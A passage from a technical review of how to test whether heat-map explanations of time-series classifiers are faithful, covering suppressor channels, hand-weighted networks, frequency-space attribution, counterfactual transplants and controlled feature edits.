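The mask is a correct answer only if the network uses every planted point and nothing else. Suppose a network detects a 60-step level shift in a 150-step series from five points just inside each edge. A faithful map gives these ten points the highest scores. If the remaining scores are tiny and random, the map's AUC-PR is only about 0.57, or 0.28 after correction for a prevalence of 0.40. The same map wins the pointing game, and nearly all of its score mass lies inside the mask, so these two measures are fairer when a network may need only part of the feature.

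Edges, which Baer and colleagues suggest as the reason for their low scores on level shifts, do not easily explain scores below zero. For long shifts in the length contrast, integrated gradients scored −0.10 on both networks, and occlusion scored −0.04 on ResNet and −0.18 on InceptionTime. The worst possible score at this prevalence, with every planted point ranked last, is about −0.28. InceptionTime's occlusion maps therefore tended to rank the background above the feature.

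Standardising could produce this result. As the earlier table shows, it leaves the long step lower than the short one (0.86 against 1.25), with a lower background (−0.57 against −0.31). A network that used these levels would treat a low background as evidence for the long step. Overwriting background points with zero would then lower the probability of class 1, while overwriting points on the step might raise it. Nobody has tested whether these networks worked this way. If they did, the maps were faithful, and the mask was wrong about which points the networks used.

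A model can reach high accuracy while using only some of the planted values, because planted regions often contain far more evidence than the task requires. In Ismail and colleagues' large boxes, at least 875 values shift by +1 or −1, depending on the class. With independent Gaussian noise, a classifier that averages n of these values has an accuracy of Φ(√n), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Three values are enough for 95.8%, which passes the benchmark's accuracy requirement. A faithful map of such a classifier would leave more than 99% of the planted values unmarked. Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not need all the informative values, which is one reason they report precision separately from recall.

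A network may also use a different feature from the planted one. In a forecasting test in *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations*, the history contains a six-step pulse that affects the future and a weaker, noisier copy elsewhere in the same channel. The ground-truth mask marks only the original. The paper's forecaster selects a few stretches of the input, and its forecast can depend only on these and on each channel's level, scale and regular cycle. The selection therefore faithfully shows which evidence specific to that series the forecast can use. With one setting of the penalty on how much input the forecaster can use, the AUROC for locating the original pulse was 0.85 to 0.88. With a weaker penalty, the forecaster selected the copy and the AUROC fell to 0.09 to 0.36, well below the 0.5 expected by chance. The low score was due to the forecaster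 learning the wrong feature rather than to an error in the explanation.

### A channel that only cancels noise

Points outside the mask can also be essential. Suppose channel 1 records a signal plus noise and channel 2 records only the same noise:

$$x_1=s+n,\qquad x_2=n,\qquad F=x_1-x_2=s$$

The model recovers the signal exactly, but it needs channel 2 to do so, even though that channel alone carries no information about the class. A channel such as x₂ is usually called a suppressor variable. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues drew attention to this problem in 2014 in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, when many researchers were reading the weights of linear models as maps of where the brain signal came from.

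Suppose channel 1 contains a signal s plus noise n, channel 2 contains only n, and the model subtracts channel 2 from channel 1. If s = 1 and n = 3, the channels contain 4 and 3, and the output is 1. Integrated gradients with a zero reference gives channel 1 a score of 4 and channel 2 a score of −3. Replacing channel 2 with zero raises the output from 1 to 4. Both results describe the model correctly, but channel 2 counts as a false positive if the explanation is scored against a mask that covers only the channel with the signal.

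A model can become more accurate by using one channel to cancel noise in another, even if it cancels only part of the noise. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) analyses a case in which the class adds +1 or −1 to channel 1 only, and the noise in the two channels is correlated. With noise variances of 0.8 in channel 1 and 0.5 in channel 2, and a correlation of 0.8, the best linear model gives the two channels weights of about equal size and opposite sign. Adding channel 2 raises the best possible accuracy from 87% to 97%.

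The paper lists popular methods that give suppressors nonzero scores, including gradients, integrated gradients, LRP, LIME and SHAP, and argues that people cannot reliably use such scores for their intended purposes. For example, a doctor who sees a highlighted channel with no link to the disease may reject a sound model, and a scientist may report a link that does not exist.

The disagreement is about what it means for a model to use a channel. If the source of the noise becomes stronger, both channels change together and x₁ − x₂ stays the same. Overwriting channel 2 alone in software does change the output, but it alters only the model's input, not the noise source. A map that highlights channel 2 is therefore evidence that the model's computation depends on this input, but not that the channel carries information about the class.

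For linear models, a correction can answer the question about the data. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, a study of magnetic brain recordings, applies it because its decoder gave weight to sources with no relevant signal. The correction multiplies the weights W by the covariance of the inputs and divides by the covariance of the target:

$$A=\Sigma_x W\,\Sigma_s^{-1}$$

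If the signal in the example has a variance of 1 and the noise a variance of 9, the calculation is

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}10&9\\9&9\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}\cdot\frac{1}{1}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

Channel 2 now gets zero. The corrected scores show where the signal is, but they no longer show what the model needs.

Many benchmarks avoid suppressors across channels by generating each channel independently, so no channel can cancel another's noise. Channels in real recordings are rarely independent. Neighbouring ECG leads, for example, pick up much of the same muscle noise. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) adds correlated backgrounds, but only to images.

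Even when channels are independent, earlier time steps can act as suppressors. In one of Ismail and colleagues' backgrounds, each value is 0.9 times the previous value plus new noise with a variance of 1. The background at the first planted point has a variance of 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3. Subtracting 0.9 times the value just before the window reduces the variance to 1. A well-trained network would therefore benefit from using that earlier value, which lies outside the mask.

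Researchers can check a trained network for both problems before they score any heat maps. If redrawing the background outside the planted window changes the output more than slightly, the network uses points outside that window. Replacing only the interior of the planted feature, and then only its edges, shows which part the network needs.

### Networks with weights set by hand

Another solution is to build the network as well as the data. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) describe an image classifier that reached 100% training accuracy using only the planted objects at the edge of the picture. It ignored those in the centre, which were also part of the intended answer. They therefore set the weights of their test networks by hand.

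Their main network finds the most common of several target colours in an image. Each colour consists of three whole numbers from 0 to 255. To recognise the number N, the network combines two ramps:

$$R_i(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big),\qquad I_N(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(R_{N-1}(x)-R_N(x)\big)$$

The first ramp is 0 up to N − 1 and 1 from N onwards, and the second rises one step later. Subtracting the second from the first detects the value N, because the result is 1 at N and 0 at every other whole number. Three of these detectors together identify a colour, and further layers count the pixels of that colour. Every pixel of a target colour therefore affects the output equally, and background pixels have no effect. The network has 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters.

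Zhang and colleagues counted a method as passing if its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was at least 0.5. Integrated gradients passed when the reference was the true background colour (20, 20, 20) but failed with black (0, 0, 0), which is barely distinguishable from it. Occlusion also passed only with the true background. DeepSHAP (also called DeepLiftShap) found the relevant pixels but often got the sign of their contribution wrong. LIME's result depended on how the software divided the image into regions, which suggests that the choice of time windows may matter as much when LIME is applied to time series.

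The researchers also used the hand-built network to check removal tests. They ranked explanation methods by three removal measures and compared each result with the ranking based on the known correct pixels. They then added connections that made the network respond unpredictably to colours it was not designed for, as a trained network might.

| Removal measure | Rank correlation, no added connections | Rank correlation, unpredictable responses |
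|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-n | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Unfamiliar inputs weakened all three measures and made the insertion ranking useless. But even without unfamiliar inputs, insertion agreed only moderately with the correct answer, so removal tests have at least one other weakness besides distribution shift.

Building a network by hand makes it certain what the network uses, but also makes it less realistic. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their network does not fully resemble a trained one, and they tested only images. If the input can vary between whole numbers, each number detector's output has a sharp peak at N, where the slope changes abruptly from +1 to −1. A plain gradient is not well defined there, so a poor result for gradient methods may be weak evidence about how they perform on smoother networks. Trained networks also spread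 evidence over many overlapping filters, which a hand-built counter does not. The researchers therefore conclude that a method that fails the test is not reliable for every network of this type, but they do not take passing as evidence that a method is.

The same idea would be easy to apply to time series. One small network could average five neighbouring points, subtract a threshold, apply a ReLU and add up the results, so that it uses the whole step to detect the raised level. Another could subtract each point from the next and respond only to the jumps at the two ends of the step. Both would perfectly separate noise-free series with a step from those without one, but the correct map would cover the whole step for the first network and only its edges for the second. A method that draws the same map for both networks fails the test, even if that map matches the planted region exactly.

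## When the evidence is a frequency, a trend or a relation between moments

A planted pulse has a known place, but some differences between classes have none. Suppose every series is a sine wave of 200 steps that starts at a random point in its cycle. Waves in class A have 5 cycles and waves in class B have 8. At any one time step, each value is as likely in one class as in the other, so a single measurement carries no information about the class. Three neighbouring measurements do, because a wave with k cycles follows the rule

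$$x_{t-1}+x_{t+1}=2\cos\Big(\frac{2\pi k}{200}\Big)\,x_t$$

The factor in front of the middle value is 1.975 for 5 cycles and 1.937 for 8. Without noise, almost any three neighbouring values are therefore enough to identify the class, although a single value is not. With noise, a longer stretch from anywhere in the series is enough.

### A correct map that explains little

Take a model that measures the strength P of each of the two waves and subtracts one from the other:

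$$F=P_8-P_5,\qquad P_k=\frac{1}{200}\Big|\sum_t x_t\,e^{-2\pi i kt/200}\Big|^2$$

For a class B wave with a height of 1, the output is 50. Integrated gradients with a zero reference gives each point half its squared value, and these scores add up to 50, as the method requires. The map has 16 identical stripes, one at each peak and trough, and no point has more than 1% of the total. Occlusion is no more helpful, because overwriting any full cycle with zeros lowers the output to about 38, so the map is almost flat.

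A second model measures only loudness, computed as half the sum of the squared values. For the same wave, it also outputs 50, and its integrated gradients map matches the first model's at every point. Both maps are correct, but a reader could not tell from them which model detects frequency and which measures loudness.

When the evidence is a trend, a heat map can highlight places where nothing special happened. Suppose a model computes the slope of the best-fitting line, and the series is a rising straight line with a mean of zero. The integrated gradients scores grow with the square of the distance from the middle, so the first and last fifths of the series receive 78% of the total score. A viewer would look for events at the two ends, although the series rises at the same rate throughout.

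### The 2023 experiments

Researchers use the term "latent features" for properties, such as frequency, that shape the whole series without appearing as a segment of it. Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi (2023) reported in *Post-hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance in Time Series* that attribution methods systematically fail to capture the importance of these features. Their journal article, *What about the Latent Space?*, extended the work with ten artificial two-class tasks.

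In four tasks, the label depended on a distinctive shape that filled a fifth of the series. In the other six, the software built each series from 1 or 10 sine waves plus noise. Only one property's distribution differed between classes in each of these tasks, either the frequency, the phase (where in its cycle the wave starts) or the height of the dominant wave. The workshop paper also names trend as a latent pattern, but none of the ten tasks tests it.

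The team trained six classifiers and compared integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, LIME, KernelSHAP and input-cell attention, a mechanism built into one of the LSTMs. The table shows the accuracy of four of the classifiers in per cent.

| Classifier | Shape | Frequency | Phase | Height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 85.4 | 97.5 | 51.6 | 99.8 |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 93.1 | 93.8 | 95.1 | 100 |
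| CNN | 62.2 | 96.1 | 96.3 | 99.8 |
| TCN | 74.4 | 96.1 | 98.4 | 99.8 |

When the label depended on a latent feature, the maps were not interpretable. Most of the networks learned the latent features better than the shapes, so poor training does not explain this. The exception is the plain LSTM, which performed at chance on phase. "Failure" here means that the maps did not reveal the property. Their scores may still have been correct, like the stripes in the example above.

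The team also used vibration recordings of bearings from Case Western Reserve University, a standard dataset for predictive maintenance in which the latent patterns are known. Three networks classified the recordings with 98.2 to 99.9% accuracy, so the problem can occur even when accuracy is high. *Interpretation of Deep Learning Models in Bearing Fault Diagnosis* gives a reason maps over time are of little use for such data. Its networks took spectrograms (grids of signal strength by frequency and time) as input, and removing the time information hardly affected their performance. They had learned average frequency profiles, which the paper describes as very specific to the test rig.

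When several maps remain unreadable, *What about the Latent Space?* recommends counterfactual examples, which pair a series with a similar one from the other class. For height and phase, these pairs made the difference in the peaks visible. Another option is to compute the suspected property first and train a network on it instead of the raw series.

### Attributing to frequencies

An existing network can also be explained in terms of frequencies without retraining. Rezaei and Liu (2025), in *Explanation Space*, convert the series x into another representation z = T(x), such as its Fourier transform, which lists the height and phase of every sine wave in it. They then place the inverse transform in front of the network M as an extra first layer:

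$$M'(z)=M\big(T^{-1}(z)\big)$$

The new network gives the same output as the old one, but its inputs are frequencies. Any attribution method can now score them.

Suppose the series in the earlier example also contains a 12-cycle wave of the same height. For the frequency detector, integrated gradients gives 50 to the 8-cycle wave and 0 to the 12-cycle wave. For the loudness meter, it gives 50 to each. The two models' frequency maps differ, but only because the series contains a wave that doesn't affect the frequency detector's output. For the 8-cycle wave alone, even the frequency maps are identical.

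Taking the Fourier transform of the finished heat map is not a substitute. For this series, the detector's map over time is a sum of waves with 0, 4, 16 and 20 cycles, with no component at 8, the only frequency that matters.

Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, apply the same idea to layer-wise relevance propagation. They first compute the relevance R of each time point n as usual. If c is what frequency k contributes to the measurement x, the extra layer splits the relevance in proportion:

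$$R_k=\sum_n\frac{c_{k,n}}{x_n}\,R_n$$

For instance, a measurement of 2 may be the sum of +3 from one wave and −1 from another. If its relevance is 4, the waves receive 6 and −2. The total is still 4, and the software only has to trace the relevance back one more layer.

They tested this on series of 2,560 points in which a network had to detect any combination of four frequencies. 94% of the positive relevance fell on the right frequencies with little noise, and 80% with strong noise. Integrated gradients did equally well, while plain gradients reached only 51% with little noise and 46% with strong noise.

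Some evidence is a frequency that occurs only at certain times, such as a tone in speech. The short-time Fourier transform cuts the series into windows and transforms each one, which gives a score for every combination of time and frequency. Shorter windows locate an event more precisely in time but less precisely in frequency. In the earlier example, a window of 20 steps contains half a cycle of one wave and four-fifths of a cycle of the other, so the two waves are hard to tell apart. In the test by Vielhaben and colleagues, the share of relevance on the right frequencies fell from 94% for the whole series to 80% for windows half as long and 36% for windows a tenth as long.

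### Shortcuts that only a frequency map reveals

Vielhaben and colleagues also added low-pitched noise to every spoken "zero" in a set of recorded digits and trained a network on them. The network learned to rely on the noise and classified 98% of recordings with added noise as "zero", whatever the digit. Its map over time looked different from a normal network's only in the silence before and after the word. The frequency map showed the relevance below 50 Hz, where the noise was.

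The result was less certain for a network that sorted single heartbeats into five categories with 95.3% accuracy. For one normal beat, the map over time suggested that the network relied on the QRS complex. In the frequency map, however, much of the relevance fell on frequency zero, which is the mean of the recording. The mean was the most relevant component for 44.3% of the test beats, and Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that the network uses a shortcut. They may be right, but the method scales each component's relevance by the component's size, and the mean is a large component in any recording not centred on zero. Adding a small constant to each recording and checking whether the predicted class changes would help show whether the network relies on the mean.

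Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025), in *Time series saliency maps*, extend integrated gradients to any invertible, differentiable transform, including those with complex numbers. They tested the method on a small network with two hand-set filters, one passing frequencies below 2.5 Hz and the other passing those above. For a pure wave, the whole score in the frequency map fell on that wave's frequency and was proportional to the filter's known response there.

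They then explained a network that estimates heart rate from a light sensor on the wrist. In a recording with an error of 0.93 beats per minute, the map marked the true heart rate and its double. In another, where the error was 26.78 beats per minute, it marked frequencies unrelated to the heart.

A removal test on 15 people supported the frequency maps. Deleting the top 3% of frequencies changed the heart-rate estimate by 66 beats per minute on average, compared with 10 for the top 3% of time points and 9 for random frequencies. But a pulse signal concentrates its energy in a few frequencies, so deleting those removes most of the waveform. Deleting the strongest frequencies in the signal would be a stricter control than deleting random ones.

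The same method can separate a trend from a seasonal pattern. Kechris and colleagues gave TimesFM, a large pretrained forecaster, an artificial series with both. One step ahead, the forecast was accurate, with an error of 0.2, and the method attributed 7.5 units to the trend and −1.96 to the season. Further ahead, the error grew to 2.14. The trend's contribution was off by 21% and the season's by only 5.1%, so the forecaster mainly underestimated the trend. A heat map over time mostly highlighted the last few points.

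### A choice of space is a hypothesis

Rezaei and Liu suggest two spaces besides frequency and time-frequency. Difference space replaces each value with its change from the previous one, so zero means "no change". Min-zero space shifts the series so that its lowest value is zero, which suits electricity-use data, where the lowest value often means "off".

They compared the spaces by sparsity, which runs from 0 for a uniform map to 1 for a map with a single nonzero score. They also overwrote every input whose score was non-negligible and counted how often the predicted label changed. The table shows their results for DeepLIFT on a ResNet, with the percentage of changed labels first and sparsity in brackets. They did not report sparsity where fewer than half the labels changed.

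| Dataset | Time | Frequency | Time-frequency | Difference | Min-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits | 88 (0.87) | 97 (0.87) | 100 (0.93) | 90 (0.88) | 90 (0.75) |
| FordA (engine noise) | 52 (0.58) | 97 (0.92) | 100 (0.87) | 51 (0.43) | 51 (0.44) |
| ECG5000 | 4 | 44 | – | 100 (0.83) | 100 (0.37) |
| ElectricDevices | 100 (0.67) | 98 (0.60) | – | 99 (0.65) | 67 (0.77) |

The results mostly matched what Rezaei and Liu expected from the nature of the data. The maps for engine noise were sparsest in frequency space, and those for heartbeats were sparsest in difference space. For GunPoint, a dataset of hand movements, they had expected the sparsest maps in difference space but found them in frequency space.

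The figures near 51% for FordA may simply result from the network assigning every heavily overwritten series to the same class. That cannot explain the 97% in frequency space, which required series from both classes to change label.

A sparse heat map is a weak reason to choose a space. The loudness meter does not distinguish between frequencies, yet its frequency map for a pure tone has a single nonzero score, because the tone contains only one frequency. Choosing frequency space is therefore a hypothesis that the model's output depends on a few frequencies, and a sparse map does not confirm it. The hypothesis can be tested by changing the input. If it holds for the 5-or-8-cycle detector, shifting the wave in time should leave the output unchanged, and changing the number of cycles should alter it.

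In each space, some evidence also always scores zero. With a zero reference, a frequency that is absent from the recording scores zero, even if the network recognises a healthy machine by the absence of a fault tone. In difference space, a flat stretch scores zero, so the map still doesn't show the stuck sensor from the first section. Kechris and colleagues warn that a poorly chosen space can produce maps that look clean but mislead. Even a sensible choice of space may only partly work. Mey and Neufeld compared explanation methods on vibrations from an electric motor that ran at many speeds, and each method was only partially successful.

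One space may also not be enough. Rezaei, Halev and Liu (2025), in *On the Necessity of Multi-Domain Explanation*, use a mathematical limit on how concentrated a signal can be. If a series of N points has nearly all its energy in a few time points, its Fourier transform must be spread out, and vice versa. With N with subscript t important time points, N with subscript f important frequencies, and ε for the part of each that lies elsewhere,

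$$N_t\,N_f\;\ge\;N\big(1-(\varepsilon_t+\varepsilon_f)\big)^2$$

They insert the time map and the frequency map of one prediction into this formula. Suppose N is 500, the time map highlights 10 points, the frequency map highlights 20 frequencies, and both ε are 0.1. The product of 10 and 20 is 200, which is below the lower limit of 320. The two maps therefore cannot describe the same feature, and a reader needs both.

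For a ResNet that forecasts electricity demand, 95% of the pairs of integrated gradients maps broke the limit. In forecasts of pedestrian numbers and temperature, the time map typically marked the last value and the frequency map a regular cycle. But the explanation method can also cause a pair to break the limit. Pairs of plain gradient maps never broke it, but LIME pairs nearly always did because LIME keeps only a few inputs. Averaging 100 LIME runs brought the maps within the limit in the example Rezaei and colleagues show.

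### Which signal properties transformers retain

All these methods trace an output back to the input. Munasinghe and Wickramanayake (2025), in *Unveiling Signal Property Usage in Transformers for Time Series Classification*, look inside the network instead. A transformer layer computes attention several times in parallel, and each of these computations is called a head. Their method, TranSPAN, has four steps:

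1. Train a decoder to reconstruct the input series from the transformer's internal representation.
2. Switch off one attention head and reconstruct the series again.
3. Use a wavelet transform, which splits a series into slow and fast parts, to measure how much of each property is lost. The properties are frequency, amplitude, phase, trend, seasonality and sharp transitions.
4. If a property drops by more than 20%, count that head as responsible for it.

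They applied this to four transformers and three datasets. Switching off heads in a standard transformer caused only small drops. TrajFormer, which is designed for movement paths, lost some information about frequency, amplitude and trend but was insensitive to seasonality. GTN, which has separate parts for time steps and channels, showed the largest and most even drops. Lower layers mostly held local properties such as sharp transitions, and deeper layers held trend and seasonality.

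A small drop may mean that the model makes weak use of a property, as Munasinghe and Wickramanayake conclude, or that several heads carry the same information, so losing one makes little difference. Some of the large drops may reflect unfamiliar input, because the decoder was not trained on representations with a missing head. Most importantly, the test measures what a decoder can recover, and a classifier may not use all the information in its internal representation. TranSPAN can suggest which space to try for a heat map, but it does not establish that the output depends on the property.

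### Order, gaps and events that act through later ones

A relation between two moments is harder to show than a frequency. Suppose every series contains a pulse and a dip, and the class depends on which comes first. A faithful map highlights both events in both classes. It shows where they are, but not that their order matters, and a model that only detects whether both are present could produce the same map. If two identical pulses are instead 40 steps apart in one class and 60 in the other, the map marks the pulses but cannot mark the distance between them. Moving one event while keeping its shape would directly test whether the model uses the order or the distance.

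It is harder to say which moments matter when an earlier event affects a later one. Suppose a model forecasts Wednesday's river level from the levels on Monday and Tuesday, and Tuesday's level depends partly on Monday's. Whether Monday's level matters then depends on whether the question is about the river or the model.

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026), a preprint from July 2026, argues that ordinary scores cannot handle such cases. It concerns global explanations, which describe a forecaster's behaviour over all its data. Its argument runs as follows:

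1. A faithful explanation must show which inputs a forecast depends on directly, that is, once all the other inputs are known.
2. An input that adds nothing once the others are known must therefore get a score of zero (conditional separation).
3. Two models that give the same output for every series that can occur must get the same scores (on-manifold evaluation).
4. Existing methods that score each input on its own break at least one of these conditions.
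5. A faithful explanation therefore needs a graph over time, with an arrow from each input to every forecast that depends on it directly.

The case against existing methods uses three small models. Let x₁ be Monday's level and x₂ Tuesday's, with x₂ = δx₁ plus new rain. The model f₁ = βx₂ uses only Tuesday's level, while f₂ = βx₂ + γx₁ uses both. One way to score Monday is to measure how far the expected forecast moves when only Monday's level is known. With β = 1, δ = 0.5 and γ = −1, this score is the same for both models, although only f₂ uses Monday's level.

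For the third model, the paper assumes no new rain, so x₂ always equals δx₁. The model f₃ = βx₂ + γ(x₂ − δx₁) then gives the same forecasts as f₁, because the term in brackets is always zero. But its gradient with respect to Monday's value, x₁, is −γδ. The table shows the scores several methods gave to Monday. FIT replaces an input with values from a generative model and measures how far the prediction shifts.

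| Method | f₁ (should be 0) | f₂ (should not be 0) | f₃ (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| FIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

These results weaken the claim about conditional separation. KernelSHAP and integrated gradients correctly give Monday zero for f₁, because they change Monday's level while holding Tuesday's fixed. SHAP fails here only in the variant that fills in missing values with ones that are likely given the known values. This contradicts the paper's proof sketch, in which both usual variants fail.

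The requirement of on-manifold evaluation is open to dispute. If Tuesday's sensor fails, f₁ and f₃ give different forecasts, and an engineer would want to know that one of them also uses Monday's level. The definition of a direct dependence, taken literally, also excludes too many dependences. When Monday's level exactly determines Tuesday's, Tuesday adds nothing once Monday is known, so neither day gets an arrow, even though the forecast varies with the river's level. The paper still draws an arrow from Tuesday.

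The weakest step in the argument is the move to a graph. In the proposed graph, arrows run only from inputs to forecasts, so it cannot show Monday acting through Tuesday. For a single forecast value, it only shows which inputs have an arrow, and an ordinary heat map with a threshold can show the same thing. The abstract attributes the problem more to how existing methods compute their scores than to the format. The examples therefore support using more realistic replacement values, as FIT and Dynamask do, but those methods hardly detected the real dependence in f₂. The paper leaves open how to build a method that meets both conditions.

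Most of the argument does not apply to explaining a single prediction. Conditional separation concerns many series, whereas Monday's and Tuesday's levels are fixed numbers in one recording. An explanation then describes how the output would change if one of them were different. For f₁, changing Monday's level alone has no effect, so a map that assigns it zero is faithful to the model, even if Monday's flood caused Tuesday's high water. The objection behind f₃ still applies, because changing only one day's level creates a pair of levels that never occurs. Removal tests cause the same kind of distribution shift.

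## Testing whether the model causally uses a highlighted region

A model causally uses a feature if changing that feature changes the output while the rest of the recording stays intact and realistic. Removal tests only approximate this, because replacing a value usually changes several properties of the signal at once.

A model causally uses a region of its input if changing that region changes the model's output, whether or not the region reflects a cause of the outcome being predicted. For example, Chaudhari and colleagues' network predicts raised troponin from an ECG. If lowering the ST segment in the file lowers the prediction, the network uses that segment, even though a raised ST segment is a sign of heart damage rather than its cause. A blocked artery does cause damage, but the network can only use the traces it leaves in the recording. A model can also use an input with no link to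 the disease, such as a channel that only cancels noise.

An edit sometimes can't change a single feature and also keep the signal realistic. In real ECGs, for example, a raised ST segment often merges with an altered T wave. Editing only the ST segment tests its effect alone but may create a rare combination of features. Adjusting the T wave to match avoids that problem but tests the combined effect of both features. Both experiments are legitimate.

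### From a region to a hypothesis

A heat map only shows a location, such as the ST segment. Covering that segment changes its level, slope, length and fine noise together. The claim that the model uses ST-segment elevation is a testable hypothesis, because it predicts which edits matter and in which direction. Raising the segment should increase the predicted risk, lowering it should reduce the risk, and reshaping it without changing its average level should have little effect. Any of these predictions can fail, whereas almost any result is compatible with the claim that the ST segment matters.

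A full test has six steps:

1. Write down the feature, the edit and the expected direction of the effect before running the network.
2. Change only that feature, in every heartbeat where it occurs.
3. Make control edits of the same size elsewhere, and to other properties of the same segment.
4. Vary the size of the edit (the dose).
5. Remove the feature from recordings that have it, and add it to recordings that lack it.
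6. Transplant the whole segment from a recording of the other class.

For ST elevation, the edit can be as simple as

$$x'_t=x_t-d\,w_t$$

where d is the dose in millivolts and the window w rises smoothly from 0 to 1 at the start of the ST segment and returns to 0 at its end. The smooth ends avoid the artificial edges that a constant replacement creates.

Two control edits are useful. One applies the same bump to the long flat stretch between heartbeats. The other adds one full cycle of a sine wave to the ST segment, which leaves its average level unchanged. The sine wave's amplitude is √2 times d, so it has about the same mean square as the level shift. The table shows made-up values for the fall in the logit for raised troponin, for a recording with an elevation of 0.20 mV.

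| Edit | 0.05 mV | 0.10 mV | 0.15 mV | 0.20 mV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the ST segment | 0.4 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Same bump between heartbeats | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Sine wave in the ST segment | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Removing the whole elevation lowers the logit by 2.6, and the controls lower it by at most 0.3, so most of the effect is specific to the level. The effect grows fastest between 0.10 and 0.15 mV, which suggests that the network responds to something like a threshold. If the sine wave had also lowered the logit by 2.4, the heat map would have correctly located the region the network uses, but the hypothesis about which feature it uses there would have been wrong.

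Step 5 removes the elevation to test whether it is necessary, then adds it to a normal recording to test whether it is sufficient. The elevation would be necessary but not sufficient if the network responded to it only when it appeared with a tall T wave.

### Transplanting a segment from another class

A counterfactual explanation is an altered version of the input that receives a different prediction. The simplest way to find one is to search for the smallest change that flips the label, but on time series this tends to produce erratic spikes. Delaney, Greene and Keane (2020), in *Instance-based Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Classification*, therefore take the new values from real data. Their method, Native Guide, works as follows:

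1. Find the training series from another class that is closest to the series in question.
2. Use the network's class activation map to choose the most influential stretch.
3. Copy the values of that stretch from the training series into the original.
4. Lengthen the stretch until the predicted label changes. In the worst case, the whole series is replaced.

Native Guide was tested on a convolutional network and five small datasets, using four detectors of unusual data to judge whether the results looked realistic. In 18 of the 20 comparisons, the detectors flagged fewer of Native Guide's series as unusual than of those from the smallest-change search. For the ECG dataset, one detector flagged 16% of Native Guide's series and 50% of the others. However, the detectors disagreed widely, so how realistic the series appear depends partly on which detector is used. For CBF, the dataset of artificial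 curves, one detector flagged none of Native Guide's series and another flagged half of them.

The flipped label does not validate the heat map, because the map only determines where the transplant starts, and the transplant then grows until the label changes. Even a useless map would eventually produce a flip. The length of the transplant is more informative. If the label flips after an average of 12 points when the transplant starts at the map's peak, but after 45 when it starts at random places, the peak marks a region that affects the model's prediction.

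A transplant needs a control because it introduces joins and another person's signal. The control is to copy the same stretch from a series of the *same* class, which introduces both but should not change the prediction. A transplant also changes every property of the stretch at once, so it only tests whether the model uses the region. Testing the hypothesis about a specific feature still requires the single-feature edit.

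*What-If Explanations Over Time* (2026), a survey of counterfactual methods, notes that relying on nearest neighbours favours common patterns and may overlook rare but valid alternatives. For example, an ECG dataset may contain several kinds of abnormality, but the nearest abnormal recording shows only one. Delaney and colleagues' method can produce more varied explanations by also using the next-nearest series.

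### When two features overlap or depend on each other

Editing one feature at a time can badly mislead if the effect of one feature depends on another. Take a recording that contains two features, and let A and B be 1 when the corresponding feature is present and 0 when it is absent. One model outputs max(A, B), so either feature is enough for an output of 1, while another outputs A × B, so it needs both.

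| | max(A, B) | A × B |
|---|---|---|
| Output with both features | 1 | 1 |
| Output with only A | 1 | 0 |
| Output with only B | 1 | 0 |
| Output with neither | 0 | 0 |
| Loss from removing A alone | 0 | 1 |
| Loss from removing B alone | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley values of A and B | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

If a model computes max(A, B) and both features are present, removing either one leaves the output at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. An occlusion map that covers one feature at a time is therefore blank, although the output depends entirely on the pair. If the plotting software stretches each map to the full colour range, tiny rounding errors may appear as bright regions. Ten heartbeats with the same abnormality can also produce a blank map, which is why step 2 edits all of them.

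For A × B, removing either feature alone lowers the output by 1, so the two drops sum to 2, twice the whole output. The occlusion map shows both features at full strength, and a reader who takes the colours as shares of the prediction will count the same evidence twice.

Shapley values avoid both problems by averaging each feature's contribution over all the orders in which features can be added. With max(A, B), the first feature added contributes 1 and the second contributes nothing. With A × B, the first contributes nothing and the second contributes 1. Each feature therefore scores 0.5 in both models, and the scores correctly sum to 1. But the two heat maps are identical, so a reader cannot tell whether either feature is enough on its own or both are needed.

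Four runs of the network settle the question, with both features, each alone, and neither:

$$I=F(A,B)-F(A)-F(B)+F(\text{neither})$$

The result, I, is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for max(A, B) and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 for A × B. It is 0 if the features add up. Checking every pair among five regions of a heartbeat takes 16 runs per recording: the original, five single removals and ten double removals. A heat map cannot show I, so these values need a separate table.

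### Giving the model a known shortcut

Controlled edits can also create a test case for heat maps in which the correct answer is known from experiment. Synthetic data with planted features show where the evidence is, but a network may not use all of it. The known-shortcut test adds a check of what the network uses:

1. Add an artefact to the training recordings of one class, for example a brief burst of electrical hum.
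2. Train one network on these recordings and a second one on clean recordings.
3. Add the artefact to new recordings of the other class, and count how often each network's prediction changes.
4. Compute heat maps for both networks on the same recordings with the artefact.

Vielhaben and colleagues ran a similar experiment, adding low-pitched noise to every spoken "zero". The second network is important because a conspicuous artefact may receive a high score whether or not the network uses it. Suppose the results are as follows, again with made-up numbers.

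| | Trained with the artefact | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions changed by adding the artefact | 90% | 2% |
| Method 1: highest score on the artefact | 85% | 80% |
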